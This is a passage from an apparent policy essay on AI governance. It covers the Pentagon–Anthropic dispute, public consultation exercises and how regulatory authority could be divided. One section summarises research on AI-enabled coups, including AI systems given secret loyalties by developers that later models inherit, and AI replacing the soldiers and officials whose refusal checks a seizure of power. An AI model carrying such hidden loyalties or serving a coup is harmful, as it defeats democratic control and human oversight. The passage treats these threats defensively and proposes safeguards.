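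If the Pentagon wins, it can insist that a supplier allow every lawful use and threaten one that objects. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports.

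The best argument for the Pentagon is that an army that depends on a company's software can't easily plan an operation if the company might object halfway through. Under Secretary Emil Michael had this worry after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, an episode that Anthropic put down to a misunderstanding. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

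But the department could have solved that problem by changing suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Thayer and Anthropic therefore agree on more than it seems. Their main dispute is whether the government may also punish a supplier it stops using. Ownership and free speech both support Anthropic on that point. Consent of the governed supports the department's right to run the military, but it does little to justify banning contractors from doing unrelated business with a company that turned down a contract.

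The "all lawful uses" standard also protects the public only as well as the law does. The main rule requiring human judgement over autonomous weapons is a department directive, which the department can rewrite. Congress could pass limits on both uses Anthropic refused. Those limits would bind every supplier and every future Secretary, and would have a better claim to the public's consent than either Amodei's contract or Hegseth's ultimatum.

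### Power in a company, power in a state

Both of the uses Anthropic refused could make it easier for a few people to take over a country. As Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research group Forethought explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), anyone seizing power has always needed other people, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders. Those people can refuse or reveal the plan, but AI that can do their jobs removes this check.

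AI could make a plot easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people who have to know about it. Suppose each of those people has a 2% chance of exposing the plot. If 200 people have to know, it stays secret less than 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). If AI does most of the work and only ten people have to know, it stays secret about 82% of the time.

Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make such a coup easier:

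- AI workers could be openly loyal to whoever leads an institution, as when a head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey him alone.
- AI could have secret loyalties, which someone at the developer builds in and which later models inherit, so that an army's systems turn out to serve a chief executive.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest models for planning, hacking and designing weapons, while everyone else relies on weaker ones.

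The first danger is greatest in a state, which already has an army. Secret loyalties are mainly a danger from companies, because they train the models. Exclusive access could arise in either a state or a company, and is more likely if developers keep their strongest models for internal use. This makes the Pentagon's concern about its supplier more reasonable than its harsh response suggests. At the May hearing, two of the appeals judges raised the department's worry that Claude is opaque, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin's answer was that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, which is true but not very reassuring.

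Forethought proposes checks on both developers and governments. Developers would prohibit helping with coups in the rules for their models' behaviour and in their government contracts, let outsiders test models for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would forbid officials to use AI for partisan ends, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to seize power. Forethought also advises against merging AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

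The Pentagon dispute shows that contract terms are a fragile check, because they can't restrain a government that can punish the company for insisting on them. A law would be stronger, but the officials most likely to misuse AI may also be the ones who enforce the law. Outside testing and buying from several suppliers are useful because they don't depend on any one person's good behaviour.

The advice against a central project counts against proposals such as MAGIC, the single international laboratory, because anyone who captured the only developer would have no rivals to stop them. People tend to favour fewer developers if they mainly fear an AI that escapes control, and more if they mainly fear a dictator.

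### Asking the public

A few organisations have tried to ask people directly. In October 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation, invited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population, to help write a "constitution," a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants used an online platform called Polis to propose principles and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers turned the statements with the broadest support into a constitution.

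The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, but put more emphasis on impartiality and making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each set of principles. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories the researchers measured.

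The experiment showed that a developer can use public input without making the model worse, but it did little to share power with the public. Anthropic chose the question, removed some statements and decided what to do with the result. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should build more capable models, or how fast.

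Other exercises gave people more time to learn and argue. Also in October 2023, Meta and Stanford University ran a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A deliberative poll measures what people think after they have considered a subject. A representative sample answers questions, reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. In spring 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to draw up recommendations on AI for the European Union. Sixty people meeting this way can consider a subject in much more depth than a thousand voting online, but a group that small is more likely to be unrepresentative by chance.

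*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers "Democracy Levels," a series of milestones for judging how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decisions about AI. A basic test is whether the organiser has to do what the public decides, and none of these three exercises passes it.

Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests a much larger exercise, in which AI models help people around the world agree on a global constitution for AI. It argues that the heads of AI companies may now be best placed to run this. They have the users and the technology, but a company that runs the discussion, summarises it with its own model and then has to follow the summary has a conflict of interest. Somebody else would have to choose the questions and check the summaries.

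Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. Yet 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed AI development, and 72% wanted independent experts to test AI.

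These answers suggest that Americans want the government to make rules and somebody else to check the facts, rather than leaving decisions to the companies or officials alone. The answers come from only one country, and they predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the call for a slowdown, so opinion may have changed since.

### Dividing authority by type of decision

OpenAI's June blueprint comes close to that arrangement. It gives a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The table compares it with a single regulator modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which writes detailed safety rules, licenses reactors, inspects them and can shut them down.

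| Decision | OpenAI's blueprint | Single regulator |
|---|---|---|
| What safety duties developers have | Congress, building on state laws | The regulator, within a statute |
| Whether a model is dangerous | CAISI, alongside other evaluators | The regulator |
| Whether to release it | The developer | The regulator |
| What happens if testing runs late | The developer may release the model | The developer waits |
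| How fast AI advances | Democratic processes, informed by CAISI | The regulator, if the statute allows |

OpenAI rejects a "single institutional gatekeeper" because good evaluation needs several sources of expertise. That is a fair reason to have several testers, but not to leave the final decision with the developer. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could find that a model is dangerous and recommend changes, and the company could publish its disagreement and release the model anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the blueprint's principle that society should decide about frontier risks through representative government, because the public would have a say over the procedure but not over whether to accept the risk.

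A single regulator makes it clear whom to blame, and voters can hold the politicians who appoint it responsible. But it also gives a president one institution to control. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is meant to be independent, with five members and no more than three from the same party, but President Trump fired one of them in June 2025 without giving a public reason. Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic gives developers more reason to fear political favouritism.

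Requiring two bodies to approve a release would reduce that danger but block more safe models. Suppose each body wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous models would get both approvals, but 19% of safe ones would be blocked. In practice the two bodies would often rely on the same tests and make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A second approval is worth requiring for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a very capable model, but probably not for a minor update that the developer could withdraw the next day.

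The four grounds suggest a division along similar lines. Legislatures would decide how much risk is acceptable, because that requires consent, and experts independent of the developer would measure it. Developers would keep the right to refuse to build or sell something, but would need public permission to impose a serious risk on others. Elected officials would direct the military use of AI within limits that Congress writes and courts enforce. Several bodies could then say no, which would suit people who think the greatest danger is going too fast, while those who think it is losing to China would want fewer.

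People outside the United States would still have no vote, but there is a precedent for consulting them. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, most European countries must notify and consult their neighbours before approving a project, such as a nuclear power station, that could do significant harm across the border. The neighbours can't veto the project, but the approving government must take their comments into account. A similar duty for frontier models would require developers' home governments to tell other countries about a model's risks before its release, when they could still object or prepare.
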